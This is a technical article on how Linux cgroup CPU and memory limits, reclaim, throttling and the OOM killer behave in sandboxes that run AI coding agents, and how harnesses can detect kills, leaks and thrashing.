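Python still doesn't read quotas. Lawson (2019), in *Way to detect CPU count inside docker container*, limited a container to one CPU on a four-core machine, and both of Python's methods for counting CPUs returned four. Python 3.13 added `os.process_cpu_count()`. psutil's *Stdlib equivalents* explains that this function counts the cores on which the process may run. It therefore reflects a cpuset but not a quota. In *Support python -Xcpu_count=&lt;n&gt; feature for container environment*, the Python developer corona10 proposed letting users set the number themselves, and argued that following the cgroup rules would add a lot of complexity and hurt performance. Python 3.13 includes that option.

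Ruby had the same gap when Kawakami proposed closing it in *Make Etc.nprocessors cgroup-aware on Linux*. In the discussion, Hiroshi Shibata added that RubyGems, Ruby's package installer, had problems in containers after it began compiling packages in parallel. So an agent can hit this problem while installing a dependency, before it runs any tests.

The table shows the counts under a two-core quota on the 64-core host. The quota is set on the process's own group, and no cpuset applies.

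| Program | Cores or workers | Setting that fixes the number at two |
|---|---|---|
| `nproc` before 9.8 | 64 | `OMP_THREAD_LIMIT=2` |
| `nproc` 9.8 or later | 2 | Not needed |
| Go 1.24 or earlier | 64 | `GOMAXPROCS=2` |
| Go 1.25 or later | 2 | Not needed |
| Current Java | 2 | Not needed, but `-XX:ActiveProcessorCount=2` works |
| Python 3.13 or later | 64 | `PYTHON_CPU_COUNT=2` |
| `pytest -n auto` | 32 | `PYTEST_XDIST_AUTO_NUM_WORKERS=2` |

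An operator can put the environment variables in the sandbox's image so the agent doesn't have to know about them. The variables won't cover every tool, and a script can override them. A virtual machine with two virtual cores is more reliable, since its kernel reports only two cores.

### Slow commands and endless loops

An agent gets no error message when its command reaches a CPU limit. The command returns its usual output and exit code, but later. If it takes too long, the harness stops it and reports a timeout without mentioning the quota. Some harnesses stop commands with SIGKILL, so the model may receive exit code 137 and misread it as a sign that the command ran out of memory.

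The model may then look for a deadlock or try to speed up code that was fast enough. A harness can prevent this by adding a line to the result such as "The kernel throttled this command in 300 of 300 periods." In many containers, the agent can also check for throttling by reading `/sys/fs/cgroup/cpu.max` and `/sys/fs/cgroup/cpu.stat`.

A timeout that works on one host may still be too short on a slower one with the same quota because, as Heo points out, the kernel counts CPU time rather than work done. Neither weights nor quotas restrict threads with real-time priority, which the scheduler runs ahead of ordinary ones. Ordinary users normally can't give themselves that priority, but root in a privileged container may be able to.

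Quotas also limit the rate of CPU use, not the total. A single-threaded endless loop under a two-core quota uses one core, so the kernel never throttles it, and it consumes 24 hours of CPU time in a day. With more threads, it could consume 48 hours. The kernel records the total in `usage_usec`, but no cgroup setting stops a group when that total reaches a limit.

CPU weights and quotas don't end the loop, but a ulimit can cap the CPU seconds of a single process, and a supervising program can watch `usage_usec` and kill the group when it gets too high. Neither method catches a command that hangs while waiting for a password or a network reply, because a waiting command uses almost no CPU time. For that, the harness needs a timeout based on elapsed time.

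## Memory limits, reclaim and memory leaks

A test run that gets half the CPU time it needs still finishes in twice the time, but a process that needs another 100 MiB of memory can't continue with only 50 MiB. The kernel can't take memory back from a process unless it first saves the contents somewhere else. The memory controller therefore takes several steps before it slows or kills any process.

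### What happens when a program asks for memory

When a pytest worker builds a 100 MiB list, the kernel at first only reserves addresses for it, so the cgroup's memory count doesn't change.

The reserved range can be far larger than the machine's memory. Frataque reported in *Antigravity repeatedly crashes on Ubuntu 24.04 due to OOM killer* that processes of Google's coding tool Antigravity reserved about 1.4 TB on a computer with 16 GB of RAM. The process the kernel killed occupied only 300 MB to 1 GB. Programs built on the Chromium browser often reserve ranges of this size, though Frataque thought the figure looked abnormal.

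The kernel hands out RAM in pages, usually of 4 KiB, so the list needs 25,600 of them. The first time the worker writes to a page, the following happens:

1. The processor finds no RAM behind the address and passes control to the kernel. This is called a page fault.
2. The kernel finds a free page of RAM and adds it to the count of the worker's cgroup and of every group above it. This is called charging.
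3. The kernel checks each count against that group's `memory.max`. If they are all within their limits, the worker carries on.
4. If a group would exceed its limit, the kernel tries to free memory inside that group while the worker waits. This is reclaim. The kernel drops file contents that it can read from disk again, and moves program memory to swap, which is disk space set aside for the purpose, if the machine has any.
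5. If reclaim frees enough memory, the worker gets its page. If repeated attempts fail, the kernel calls the OOM killer, which kills a process in the group.

The program normally gets no error. Heo writes that ordinary single-page memory requests always succeed unless the OOM killer selects the requesting process. Python therefore can't raise a `MemoryError`, and the tests can't clean up after themselves. But some requests that the kernel makes on a program's behalf can fail with ENOMEM ("Cannot allocate memory").

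### What counts towards the limit

A group's `memory.current` file holds its total, including its child groups, and `memory.stat` breaks the total down. These are the main entries:

| Kind of memory | Entry in `memory.stat` | Example in a sandbox | Can the kernel free it without swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program memory | `anon` | Python objects, a compiler's working data | No |
| Page cache | `file` | Source code, installed packages, test data | Yes, after saving any changes to disk |
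| Files held in memory | `shmem`, also included in `file` | Anything in `/dev/shm` | No |
| Kernel data | `kernel` | File names and details, thread stacks | Partly |
| Network buffers | `sock` | Data waiting to be sent | Only once the data has moved on |

The third row concerns tmpfs, a file system that keeps its files in memory. `/dev/shm`, which programs use to share data, is a tmpfs, and so is `/tmp` on some distributions. If a test writes a 400 MiB file to a tmpfs, the kernel charges 400 MiB to the test's cgroup. The charge remains after the test exits or is killed, because the file still exists. An agent that runs out of memory for this reason has to delete the file.

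The charge for a shared page can move from the group that first used it to another group. If the first group runs short of memory and the kernel drops the page from the cache, the next group to read the page is charged for it. According to Heo, shared memory therefore tends to end up charged to a group that has room for it.

Heo describes cgroup memory accounting as not completely watertight. Huge pages that an administrator has reserved count only if the cgroup file system is mounted with a special option, and memory on a graphics card doesn't count.

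### Three workers fit and four don't

Suppose `sandbox-c` has a `memory.max` of 2 GiB (2,048 MiB), which covers the harness and its commands together. The host has no swap. The harness uses 185 MiB, and each test worker needs 500 MiB.

| Test workers | Memory needed | Left under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,185 MiB | 863 MiB |
| 3 | 1,685 MiB | 363 MiB |
| 4 | 2,185 MiB | 137 MiB too little |

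With four workers, all the processes start normally, because each one's memory grows gradually. The kernel kills a process only when total memory use reaches 2,048 MiB, which may be well into the test run.

Now suppose three workers read 1.5 GiB of source files, packages and test data. The kernel keeps as much of this as it can in the page cache, so `memory.current` climbs from 1,685 to about 2,048 MiB and stays there. Of that total, 363 MiB is cache, and the kernel can drop old parts of it whenever a worker needs another page, so the sandbox is less full than it appears.

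A harness that raises an alarm at 90% of the limit would do so during every run like this. Kubernetes avoids part of the problem by subtracting `inactive_file`, the cached data that programs haven't used recently, from the total. In this example, the harness could also add up `anon`, `shmem` and `kernel` to estimate how much memory Linux can't easily reclaim.

The `max` counter in `memory.events` rises whenever the group is about to exceed its limit, even if the kernel then frees enough cache, so a high number is often harmless. A rise in the `oom` counter is serious because it means reclaim failed and a request for memory was about to fail.

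Cache isn't always dispensable, however, because it also holds programs' own code. If the workers' data leaves only a few megabytes for cache, the kernel keeps dropping code that the processor needs again a moment later. Each reclaim succeeds, so the kernel doesn't call the OOM killer, but the workers spend most of their time waiting for the disk. The counter `workingset_refault_file` in `memory.stat` then rises quickly, because it counts file pages that the kernel dropped and soon had to read again.

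### The five settings

| File | Default | What the kernel does |
|---|---|---|
| `memory.max` | No limit | At this amount, it reclaims memory and, if that fails, calls the OOM killer |
| `memory.high` | No limit | Above this amount, it reclaims memory and slows the group's processes, without calling the OOM killer |
| `memory.low` | 0 | Up to this amount, it takes memory from unprotected groups first |
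| `memory.min` | 0 | Up to this amount, it never takes memory back, even if it has to kill a process instead |
| `memory.swap.max` | No limit | At this amount, it stops moving the group's program memory to swap |

Operators can change all five while the group is running. Lowering `memory.max` below current use makes the kernel reclaim memory immediately and kill a process if it can't reclaim enough.

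The two protections, `memory.low` and `memory.min`, suit a harness that has to stay responsive while its commands fill the sandbox. This command protects 256 MiB:

```
echo 256M > /sys/fs/cgroup/sandbox-c/harness/memory.low
```

When `sandbox-c` reaches its own limit, the kernel now reclaims memory from the commands first. If the whole host runs short of memory, the protection normally has no effect, because the kernel caps it at the `memory.low` of `sandbox-c`, which is still zero. The operator has to set that value as well. Neither protection stops the OOM killer from killing the harness, and Heo warns that too high a `memory.min` can lead to constant kills.

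### Slowing a group with memory.high

If a group exceeds `memory.high`, the kernel makes its processes reclaim memory when they ask for more. If the group is still over the limit afterwards, the kernel makes them sleep. In the kernel's source code, the sleep for each further 256 KiB (64 pages) is roughly:

```
delay = 64 seconds × (excess / memory.high)²     (at most 2 seconds)
```

At 5% over the limit, a process sleeps for 0.16 seconds per 256 KiB. At 10% it sleeps for 0.64 seconds, and from about 18% it sleeps for the maximum of two seconds. At that rate a worker would need more than an hour to fill 500 MiB.

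Suppose `sandbox-c` has a `memory.high` of 1,800 MiB and a `memory.max` of 2,048 MiB, and a single process keeps requesting memory that the kernel can't reclaim. By the formula, the process sleeps for a total of nearly seven minutes before it uses up the 248 MiB between the two limits. Four processes would use it up in under two minutes, because each sleeps separately. Without a `memory.max`, the group would keep growing at this pace until the command finished or the host ran out of memory.

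To the agent, this looks like a command that has stopped printing output. The command uses almost no CPU time, and `cpu.stat` shows no throttling, so the agent may conclude that the code has deadlocked. The `high` counter in `memory.events` shows the real cause, as does `memory.pressure`, which records how much time processes lose waiting for memory. A `memory.pressure` line beginning `full avg10=92.00` means that for 92% of the last ten seconds, every process in the group that had work to do was waiting for memory.

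Heo recommends `memory.high` as the main way to control memory, provided another program watches the group. The slowdown when a group exceeds this limit gives that program time to raise the limit or end the command. Few simple sandboxes have such a program. Without one, a group can stay nearly stopped until a timeout ends the command, so an operator is better off using `memory.max` alone, which at least makes the command fail quickly.

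### Swap limits

In version 2, RAM and swap have separate limits. A group with a `memory.max` of 2 GiB and a `memory.swap.max` of 1 GiB can hold up to 3 GiB in total. Docker's `--memory` option allows a container as much swap as RAM unless the operator also sets `--memory-swap`, so on a host with swap, a container started with `--memory=2g` may hold 4 GiB.

With swap, the four workers from the example would fit, because the kernel would only have to move 137 MiB to disk. If that memory holds data the tests loaded once and no longer use, the run is barely slower. If the workers constantly use all their memory, the kernel has to keep moving pages between RAM and disk (thrashing), and the run may take many times longer.

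Thrashing can affect the whole host. In *Severe memory leak in Composer 2 exhausts 32GB RAM*, a user of the code editor Cursor described a computer that became completely unresponsive. Cursor attributed the freeze to swap thrashing.

Many operators set `memory.swap.max` to `0` for sandboxes so that a command that needs too much memory fails early. This also prevents the use of zswap, which keeps compressed pages in RAM instead of writing them to disk. To allow zswap but not swapping to disk, an operator can leave `memory.swap.max` above zero and write `0` to `memory.zswap.writeback`.

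`memory.swap.high` slows all of a group's further requests for memory once its swap use passes a threshold. Heo describes this threshold as a point of no return, meant to give a supervising program time to deal with the group. He says healthy programs shouldn't reach it.

### Telling a leak from a burst

A burst is a rise in memory use that ends when the work does. A leak is memory that a program no longer needs but never releases. Mitchell Hashimoto found a typical example in the terminal program Ghostty. Ghostty stored text in blocks of memory, most of them a standard size. It sometimes treated an oversized block as a standard one when freeing it, and so never returned the block to the kernel. Oversized blocks were rare until people began using Ghostty to run Claude Code, whose output regularly needed them.

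A single reading of `memory.current` isn't enough to distinguish a leak from a burst, so the harness has to compare readings taken after several runs of the same command. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 185 MiB is in use at the start and each run temporarily needs 500 MiB. In the second row, 50 MiB of that remains in use after each run. In the third, each run also reads 300 MiB of new files. The figures are in MiB and exclude kernel data.

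| Cause | `memory.peak` during runs 1, 2 and 3 | `memory.current` after each run | `anon` after each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | 685, 685, 685 | 185, 185, 185 | 185, 185, 185 |
| Leak | 685, 735, 785 | 235, 285, 335 | 235, 285, 335 |
| File cache | 985, 1,285, 1,585 | 485, 785, 1,085 | 185, 185, 185 |

Because of the cache, `memory.current` rises faster than the leak grows, so `anon` is the figure to watch. A leak into tmpfs files appears in `shmem` instead. Three runs may be too few, because many programs fill internal caches at first and then their memory use levels off. If `anon` is still rising by the same amount per run after ten runs, a leak is much more likely.

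The `memory.peak` file records the highest total since the group was created, so a large peak from an earlier command would hide the later ones. On newer kernels, a harness can reset it by writing any text to the file, but the reset applies only to readings through the same open file. In Python, that looks like this:

```
fd = os.open("/sys/fs/cgroup/sandbox-c/memory.peak", os.O_RDWR)
os.write(fd, b"reset")
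# run the command here
peak = int(os.pread(fd, 32, 0))
```

The peak includes cache, so a command that reads many files may show a peak equal to the limit even if its own memory use is modest.

An operator can also check whether the growth was cache by clearing most of the cache. On kernels that support the option, writing `1G swappiness=0` to `memory.reclaim` makes the kernel try to free 1 GiB from the group while swapping out as little program memory as possible. If `memory.current` then falls back to its old level, the growth was cache. The next command may run more slowly because the kernel has to read its files from disk again.

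### How many runs a leak survives

Suppose the three-worker test run in `sandbox-c` leaves 50 MiB behind each time. Cache doesn't matter here, because the kernel can drop it, so the number of complete runs is:

```
runs = (limit − harness − workers) / leak per run, rounded down
     = (2,048 − 185 − 1,500) / 50
     = 7
```

The eighth run starts with 350 MiB already leaked, which brings the total to 2,035 MiB once the workers have loaded their data. It runs out of memory after leaking another 13 MiB. With a single worker, the sandbox would complete 27 runs.

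Because seven runs succeed and the eighth fails, the agent may wrongly attribute the failure to its last edit. Zheng and colleagues found that agents do repeat tests this often. A swap allowance of 1 GiB would delay the failure by another 20 runs with little slowdown, because programs rarely read leaked memory again.

### Leaks that outlast the command

When a process ends, the kernel frees its private memory, including any it leaked. Course slides from UT Austin on writing scripts for Claude Code warn that 1 MB leaked on each of 1,000 calls adds up to 1 GB. If the script starts as a new process on each call, the leaks add up only if something outlasts the call, such as a file in `/dev/shm` or a process that the script left running.

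Memory commonly builds up when a harness keeps one Python process open between tool calls, as a notebook does, so that the model can load a table in one call and analyse it in the next. Every variable stays in memory until the model deletes it or the process ends. If the model loads a 400 MiB table and saves each cleaned version under a new name, `sandbox-c` can hold four copies alongside the harness but not a fifth.

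Deleting variables may not release their memory. IPython, the interpreter behind most Python notebooks, also keeps the results it has displayed, so a table can stay in memory after its variable is deleted. Even after Python has freed an object, its memory allocator may keep the pages for reuse. Restarting the interpreter reliably returns the memory but also loses the model's variables. A harness can restart it between tasks and run the steps that use the most memory in separate processes.

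The agent harness can also leak memory, and it often runs for hours. On 31 January 2026, Anthropic reported memory leaks in Claude Code 2.1.27 and told users to update to 2.1.29 (*Some users are experiencing memory leaks in Claude Code 2.1.27*, 2026). Claude Code's changelog (Anthropic, 2026) later described a new limit on the cache of files the agent had read for editing. The cache had held up to 1,000 complete files, and since July it has been limited to 16 MB. A cgroup counts the memory used by a cache with no byte limit the same way it counts leaked memory, though such a cache isn't strictly a leak.

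Cursor had a similar problem. According to its reply in the Composer thread, saved checkpoints, tool results and lists of edits built up in memory. The program crashed at about 4 GB on Windows, but it had no such cap on Linux, so it could use all the RAM.

*OOM in cli (please reduce the title limit)*, a report about Cursor's command-line agent, includes a log of the harness itself running out of memory. The agent ran on Node.js, which regularly searches its heap, the memory where it keeps a program's data, for objects that the program can no longer reach, and frees them. After almost 16 minutes, one search shrank the heap only from 4,093.8 to 4,090.9 MB, and Node.js then stopped the program with the message "JavaScript heap out of memory". The program could still reach nearly all of that data, so the agent either had a leak or kept more output than it should have.

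In a 2 GiB sandbox, the kernel would have killed this harness before Node.js reached its own heap limit of about 4 GB, so the message would never have appeared. An operator can lower the Node.js limit with `--max-old-space-size` to leave room below the cgroup limit for the commands and for memory outside the heap.

Anthropic's Claude Code has a `/heapdump` command for investigating growth in the harness's own memory use. It reports how much memory is inside and outside the JavaScript heap and lists signs of a leak, such as a high growth rate. It also saves a snapshot containing the whole conversation and any credentials. The snapshot is saved in a folder in the user's home directory, so inside a sandbox the agent's later commands may be able to read it.

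### A search that used all the memory

Some of the largest increases in memory use come from a single command that looks harmless. On macOS and Linux, Anthropic replaced Claude Code's separate Grep tool with a built-in copy of the pattern-search program ugrep, which the model runs through the shell. Users then reported processes growing to many gigabytes. Aident AI's *Claude Code Using 20 GB RAM?*, a guide from a company that sells tools for agents, summarises two of these reports, issues 84960 and 85015 in Claude Code's issue tracker.

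One user on Linux found that a ugrep search was using more and more memory, after first blaming a leaking subagent (a second agent that the first one starts). The process had a version number for a name because ugrep was running from Claude Code's own program file, but its command line showed that it was a search. The search pattern contained several repeats such as `{0,16}`, meaning "up to 16 times", and memory rose even when the file to search was empty.

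The search program used the memory to prepare the pattern. Before reading any text, such a program can compile the pattern into a table of states, each recording what has matched so far and what may come next. For one `{0,16}` repeat, the table has to distinguish 17 counts, from 0 to 16. If a pattern has four such repeats and the text doesn't show where one ends and the next begins, there are 17⁴, or 83,521, combinations of counts, and the table may need states for many of them.

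GNU warns in its grep manual that large repeat counts can use a lot of memory and that some patterns need exponential time and space. A GNU bug report (2020) covers a different kind of pattern, with about 80,000 alternatives. When a developer ran it on `/dev/null`, which is always empty, grep used 32 GB of memory and triggered 12 million page faults before the kernel killed it after 58 seconds, with exit code 137.

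At that average rate, a search would reach a 2 GiB limit in about four seconds, too fast for a supervising program that checks memory every 30 seconds or for a two-minute timeout. Aident AI adds that in the Claude Code case, the shell tool's timeout didn't reliably stop the search because the process had detached from the command that started it. The process would still have been in the same cgroup, so a memory limit would have stopped it.

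Aident AI also mentions Linux processes that the kernel killed at 14.5 and 21.3 GiB, but doesn't say whether a search led to this. It recommends using the built-in Grep tool instead, but Anthropic removed that tool from some builds. A simpler pattern, or several separate searches, would work on any build. On 18 August 2026 Anthropic changed the built-in search so that such patterns fail quickly instead of using up memory.

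Other tools can fail in the same way. In *Linux OOM kills Cursor*, a user with 549 large shell scripts reported that ShellCheck, a script checker, grew to between 11 and 27 GiB while an agent was working. ShellCheck and the editor shared a cgroup, which peaked at about 28 GiB of RAM and 29 GiB of swap on a machine with 31 GiB of RAM. Cursor attributed the growth to ShellCheck's extended analysis and said that turning it off had reportedly cut peak use from about 30 GB to 4 GB. Cursor also acknowledged a known gap in how it isolates child processes on Linux.

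Four days before its search fix, Anthropic added a more general safeguard to Claude Code on Linux, a memory cgroup for shell commands. It is off by default, and users turn it on with the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_TOOL_MEMORY_LIMIT`. For programs without such an option, the operator can set the limit from outside with systemd's `MemoryMax` setting or Docker's `--memory` option. A reply in *Antigravity*, a thread on Google's developer forum about a leak that kept blocking a rented server, recommended either one so that only the leaking program would crash. The suggested limit, 80% of the server's RAM, suits a machine that runs only one agent.

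## The out-of-memory killer and what the agent sees

When reclaim can't free enough memory, the kernel calls the out-of-memory (OOM) killer, which picks a process and ends it with SIGKILL. That process may be one the agent started, the harness, or, if the whole machine is short of memory, a program in another sandbox.

### A full cgroup and a full host

If a cgroup reaches its `memory.max`, the kernel considers only the processes in that cgroup and its descendants for killing. The cgroup can't exceed its limit even if the host has 100 GiB free.

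If the host itself runs out of memory, the kernel can kill nearly any process on it, even one that is within its cgroup limit. The exceptions are the kernel's own threads, process 1 (the program that starts all the others) and processes explicitly marked as exempt.

The earlier host has 6 GiB of RAM and two sandboxes limited to 4 GiB each. In `sandbox-a`, an agent is building a program, and the linker, a single process, uses 2,500 MiB. In `sandbox-b`, 15 test workers use 200 MiB each, 3,000 MiB in total. The harnesses and the host's own programs fill the rest. When the host runs out of memory, the kernel compares the memory use of individual processes, not groups, so it kills the linker even though `sandbox-b` uses more memory. The agent in `sandbox-a` may be unable to reproduce the failure, because part of the cause was in the other sandbox.

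The host's kernel log shows whether the host or a cgroup ran out of memory. The entry starts with "Out of memory" for the host and "Memory cgroup out of memory" for a cgroup. Red Hat's *Migrating from CGroup v1 to CGroup v2 causing OOM in RHOCP 4* quotes a cgroup entry for a process that had reserved about 8.7 GiB and was using about 2 GiB of RAM. Processes in a container usually can't read this log, so the agent can't check it.

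Many developers run agents directly on their desktop computers, where a memory shortage can also end the desktop session. Rudra (2026), in *Ubuntu Would Rather Kill Your Apps Before It Takes Down The Session*, reported that Ubuntu 26.10 changes its out-of-memory policy to kill applications before the session.

### How the kernel picks a process

The kernel gives each candidate a score and kills the one with the highest. In the Linux kernel's source code, the score is:

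```
score = resident pages + swapped pages + page-table pages
        + oom_score_adj × (allowed pages / 1000)
```

The kernel uses page tables to record where each piece of a process's memory is. `oom_score_adj` is an adjustment from −1,000 to 1,000. It is normally 0, and each process inherits it from its parent. The allowed pages are the cgroup's limit plus any swap it may use, or all RAM and swap if the host has run out of memory.

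The `sandbox-c` described earlier has a memory limit of 2 GiB (2,048 MiB) and no swap. Its harness uses 185 MiB, which leaves 1,863 MiB for test workers. The table shows which process the kernel kills when the cgroup reaches its memory limit. It assumes that all workers use the same amount of memory and ignores page tables, cache and small processes. Scores are in MiB.

| Situation | Harness's score | Each worker's score | Victim |
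|---|---|---|---|
| 4 workers | 185 | 466 | A worker |
| 10 workers | 185 | 186 | A worker |
| 16 workers | 185 | 116 | The harness |
| 3 workers, and the harness has leaked memory | 700 | 449 | The harness |
| 16 workers with `oom_score_adj` at 500 | 185 | 1,140 | A worker |

With 11 or more equally sized workers, the harness is the largest process, so the out-of-memory killer kills it, no matter which process requested the last page. This happens even though the workers together use ten times as much memory as the harness. A tool that counts the host's cores and starts 16 workers can therefore end the whole agent run.

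Killing one of four workers frees about 466 MiB, enough for the other three to finish. But pytest's parallel add-on replaces crashed workers, by default up to 16 times in a four-worker run, so the sandbox can run out of memory again.

Older kernels scored processes by reserved memory instead of resident memory. According to *oom*, the Linux kernel message that accompanied the change, scoring resident memory better predicts how much memory a kill will free. It also helps on desktops where the kernel had been killing KDE or GNOME instead of the program using up the memory.

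The prediction can still be wrong. A file in `/dev/shm` counts towards the group's limit, but it adds nothing to a process's score unless the process has mapped the file into its own memory. If such files occupy 1.5 GiB of `sandbox-c`, the kernel may kill one process after another while the files continue to occupy that memory.

The page counts were unreliable on large machines for several years because newer kernels kept only approximate counts to save time. Desnoyers (2026), in *mm*, a patch to the kernel's memory-management code, warned that a count could be wrong by as much as a gigabyte, twice the size of a worker in this example. The kernel could then kill the wrong process. The fix, which was in the source code by April, makes the OOM killer calculate exact counts. In a test with 10,000 processes, this raised its running time from 3 to 80 milliseconds.

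### Protecting the harness

An operator can make the kernel prefer the agent's commands by raising their `oom_score_adj`. The `choom` program does this for a single command:

```
choom -n 500 -- pytest -n 16
```

In a 2 GiB group without swap, a value of 500 adds about 1,023 MiB to each process's score, which produces the last row of the table. A process can raise its own value without special rights, so the harness can also raise it between the fork and the exec. Lowering the value below the last one set by a privileged process requires a privilege that ordinary users lack. The Linux man page *proc_pid_oom_score_adj(5)* still lists a 3% bonus for root processes, but the current source code does not include it.

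A value of −1,000 exempts a process from the killer completely. If a harness has this value, the commands it starts inherit the exemption. If every process in the group is exempt and the group reaches its limit, the kernel finds nothing to kill, and a process that needs another page can hang while the kernel retries the same page fault. If the whole host runs out of memory and the kernel finds nothing to kill, it panics, which halts the machine. A harness with this value must therefore set the value for its commands back to 0 or higher before they start.

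Separate limits, like those in `sandbox-a`, work better than scores. This command leaves 348 MiB of `sandbox-c` for the harness:

```
echo 1700M > /sys/fs/cgroup/sandbox-c/commands/memory.max
```

The harness is then at risk only if it outgrows its 348 MiB or the host runs out.

Kubernetes uses `oom_score_adj` to decide which processes are killed first when a whole machine runs out of memory. Scrivano explains in *Kubernetes On Cgroup v2* that the kubelet, Kubernetes' own program on each machine, gets a value of −999, and that Best Effort pods, which request no CPU or memory, are killed first. Containers that request only part of the machine's memory get values in between, with lower values for larger requests. An operator who requests no memory for a sandbox, perhaps to fit more of them on a machine, makes it one of the first to be killed.

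### Killing the whole group

Losing one process can make the rest of a command useless. A test runner may wait forever for a dead worker, or tests may keep failing because their database is gone. If a group's `memory.oom.group` file is set to `1`, the out-of-memory killer kills all processes in the group and the groups below it together. According to Heo, the only exceptions are processes with an `oom_score_adj` of −1,000.

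The kernel's default is 0, which means it kills one process. For an agent, the setting makes most sense on `commands`:

```
echo 1 > /sys/fs/cgroup/sandbox-c/commands/memory.oom.group
```

The harness then survives, and the tool call ends immediately with a clear failure. But the kernel also kills everything else in `commands`, such as a development server that the agent started earlier. Setting it on `sandbox-c` instead would make the kernel kill the harness too.

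Kubernetes has the opposite default. Since release 1.28, it sets `memory.oom.group` to 1 for containers on cgroup version 2. Engineers at PFN, a Japanese AI company, thought users should be able to choose, so they ran a patched kubelet and later got a change accepted into Kubernetes. Release 1.32 added the resulting option, `singleProcessOOMKill`. Users who want the old behaviour can set it to true. Google Cloud offers the same option for its managed machines.

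The default can surprise people when they move to cgroup version 2. 2i2c's *Fixing out-of-memory behaviour in recent Kubernetes deployments* describes a 2026 case on shared notebook servers for researchers. Before an upgrade to Kubernetes 1.34, when a user's notebook ran out of memory, only its Python process died and restarted. After the upgrade, the kernel killed every process in the user's pod. The engineers found nothing relevant in the release notes for 1.32 to 1.34. The upgrade had also switched the machines from cgroup version 1 to version 2, which activated a default that Kubernetes had introduced several releases earlier.

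A coding agent can also lose all its edits to a repository this way. If the harness runs outside the container and sends commands in, a test run that uses too much memory kills the container's main process too. Kubernetes then normally starts a new container from the original image. Unless the project is on a separate volume, the agent's next command runs on the repository as it was at the start.

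systemd has its own rule for services. By default, if the kernel kills one process in a service for lack of memory, systemd stops the entire service, so one dead test worker could take down a harness that runs as a service. Services with `Delegate=yes` are an exception and keep running. The `OOMPolicy` setting changes this.

### What reaches the model

A program runs no more code after SIGKILL, so it can't report an error or finish writing a file. Output it has already produced can also be lost. Python, for example, usually collects several kilobytes of output before passing it to the harness, and whatever it hasn't passed on disappears when the process is killed. The last test named in the output may therefore have finished long before the one that used up the memory ran.

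What the model receives depends on which process died:

| Process that the kernel kills | What the model typically receives |
|---|---|
| The only program in the command | The word "Killed" or no message, and exit code 137 |
| One of several pytest workers | A failed test, a note that a worker crashed, and exit code 1 |
| A compiler started by `make` | "Killed signal terminated program cc1plus", and exit code 2 |
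| pytest in `pytest \| tail -20` | The last lines that pytest managed to print, and exit code 0 |
| A shell or Python session kept open between tool calls | An error from the harness, and the loss of all variables |
| The harness | Nothing, because the run has stopped |

The fourth row is the most misleading. A shell normally reports the exit code of the last program in a pipeline, which here is `tail`, and `tail` succeeded. Agents often shorten output this way, so a killed test run can look like a successful one with little output. Running `set -o pipefail` first makes the shell report 137 instead. In the second row, the agent sees an ordinary test failure and may start changing code that works.

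The exit code also depends on how the harness starts the command. Python's `subprocess` module reports −9 if the kernel kills the process that the harness started directly, and 137 if the harness started a shell, the kernel killed the shell's child, and the shell passed on the result. A harness that checks only for 137 will miss kills of processes it started directly.

Leftover files can make later tool calls fail. If the kernel kills Git while Git is updating its list of tracked files, the file `.git/index.lock` stays behind, and later commands that update the list fail until someone deletes that file. An interrupted package installation may need repair before the next one can start. The kernel releases the locks it manages for a process when the process dies, so only locks that consist of a file on disk go stale.

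### Telling a kill from a timeout

Exit code 137 doesn't show what sent the SIGKILL. It may have come from a harness enforcing a timeout, or from `docker stop`, which sends SIGKILL if a container hasn't exited after ten seconds. The `timeout` program normally returns 124, but `timeout -s KILL 60 pytest` also returns 137.

The group's `memory.events` file settles most cases. After a memory kill, it might contain:

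```
low 0
high 0
max 412
oom 1
oom_kill 1
oom_group_kill 0
```

The `oom_kill` counter records how many processes in the group the kernel has killed for lack of memory. The harness should read it before and after each command, because it never goes back down. The kernel raises the counter before it sends the signal, so by the time the harness notices a death, the new figure is already there. The harness also knows whether its own timer ran out, and the two facts together usually give the answer:

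| Did the timer run out? | Did `oom_kill` rise? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Lack of memory |
| Yes | No | The timeout |
| Yes | Yes | A process died for lack of memory, and the rest hung until the timeout |
| No | No | Another program sent the signal |

The `oom` counter can miss kills that `oom_kill` records. Kubernetes gives the pod's group and the container's group the same memory limit. According to *cgroup2*, a change to code that monitors containers, the kernel then records the out-of-memory event in the pod's `oom` counter, while the container's group shows only a rise in `oom_kill`. When the whole host runs out of memory, `oom_kill` also rises in the victim's group without a rise in `oom`. To find out which limit caused a kill, the operator has to check the groups further up the hierarchy and the kernel log.

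An agent can often read these counters itself at `/sys/fs/cgroup/memory.events`. A restarted container has a new group, however, with all counters at zero.

### When the harness dies too

If a harness shares a memory limit with its commands, the out-of-memory killer can kill the harness, which then can't report that it was killed. The operator sees only that the run stopped, and a benchmark may record it as a failed attempt by the model.

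Zheng and colleagues argue that killing and restarting is unusually wasteful for agents. Starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of total task time in their measurements. A restart also loses the conversation held in memory, and the new attempt may take a completely different route to a solution. They say the conversation can't be saved and restored, but that isn't true of every agent. Claude Code writes its conversations to disk and can resume them if the disk survives, though open sessions and running programs are still lost.

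A harness outside the limited group avoids most of this. It can read the counters after a kill, restart the shell and tell the model what happened. If the host itself runs out of memory, the kernel can still kill the harness, whichever group it is in.

If the agent reruns a killed command under the same memory limit, the kernel will often kill it again. Zheng and colleagues' figures on repeated test commands come from containers with no limits, so they don't show how agents react to a memory kill. Their system adds an explanation to the command's error output, in the hope that the agent will try something smaller. But they tested it by replaying recorded memory use, so no model read those messages.

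### Killing earlier, from outside the kernel

The kernel's OOM killer acts very late. As long as reclaim keeps freeing a little memory, test workers can thrash until a timeout ends them.

Pressure stall information (PSI) measures the time they lose. Each group's `memory.pressure` file has two lines:

```
some avg10=71.40 avg60=38.02 avg300=9.15 total=48211907
full avg10=64.85 avg60=33.60 avg300=7.98 total=41733520
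```

The `some` line gives the share of time when at least one process was waiting for memory. The `full` line counts only the time when every process with work to do was waiting. The averages are percentages over the last 10, 60 and 300 seconds, and the totals are in microseconds. A program can ask the kernel to notify it when waiting passes a threshold.

Two background programs, Meta's oomd and systemd's systemd-oomd, use these figures to kill a group before the kernel would act. By default, systemd-oomd acts when a monitored group's `full` pressure stays above 60% for 30 seconds, or when the machine has used more than 90% of both its RAM and its swap. It kills a whole cgroup rather than just one process. On a desktop, everything started from one terminal tab often shares a cgroup, so the agent harness is killed along with its tests. These kills don't increase the `oom_kill` count, so they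 fall into the last row of the earlier table.

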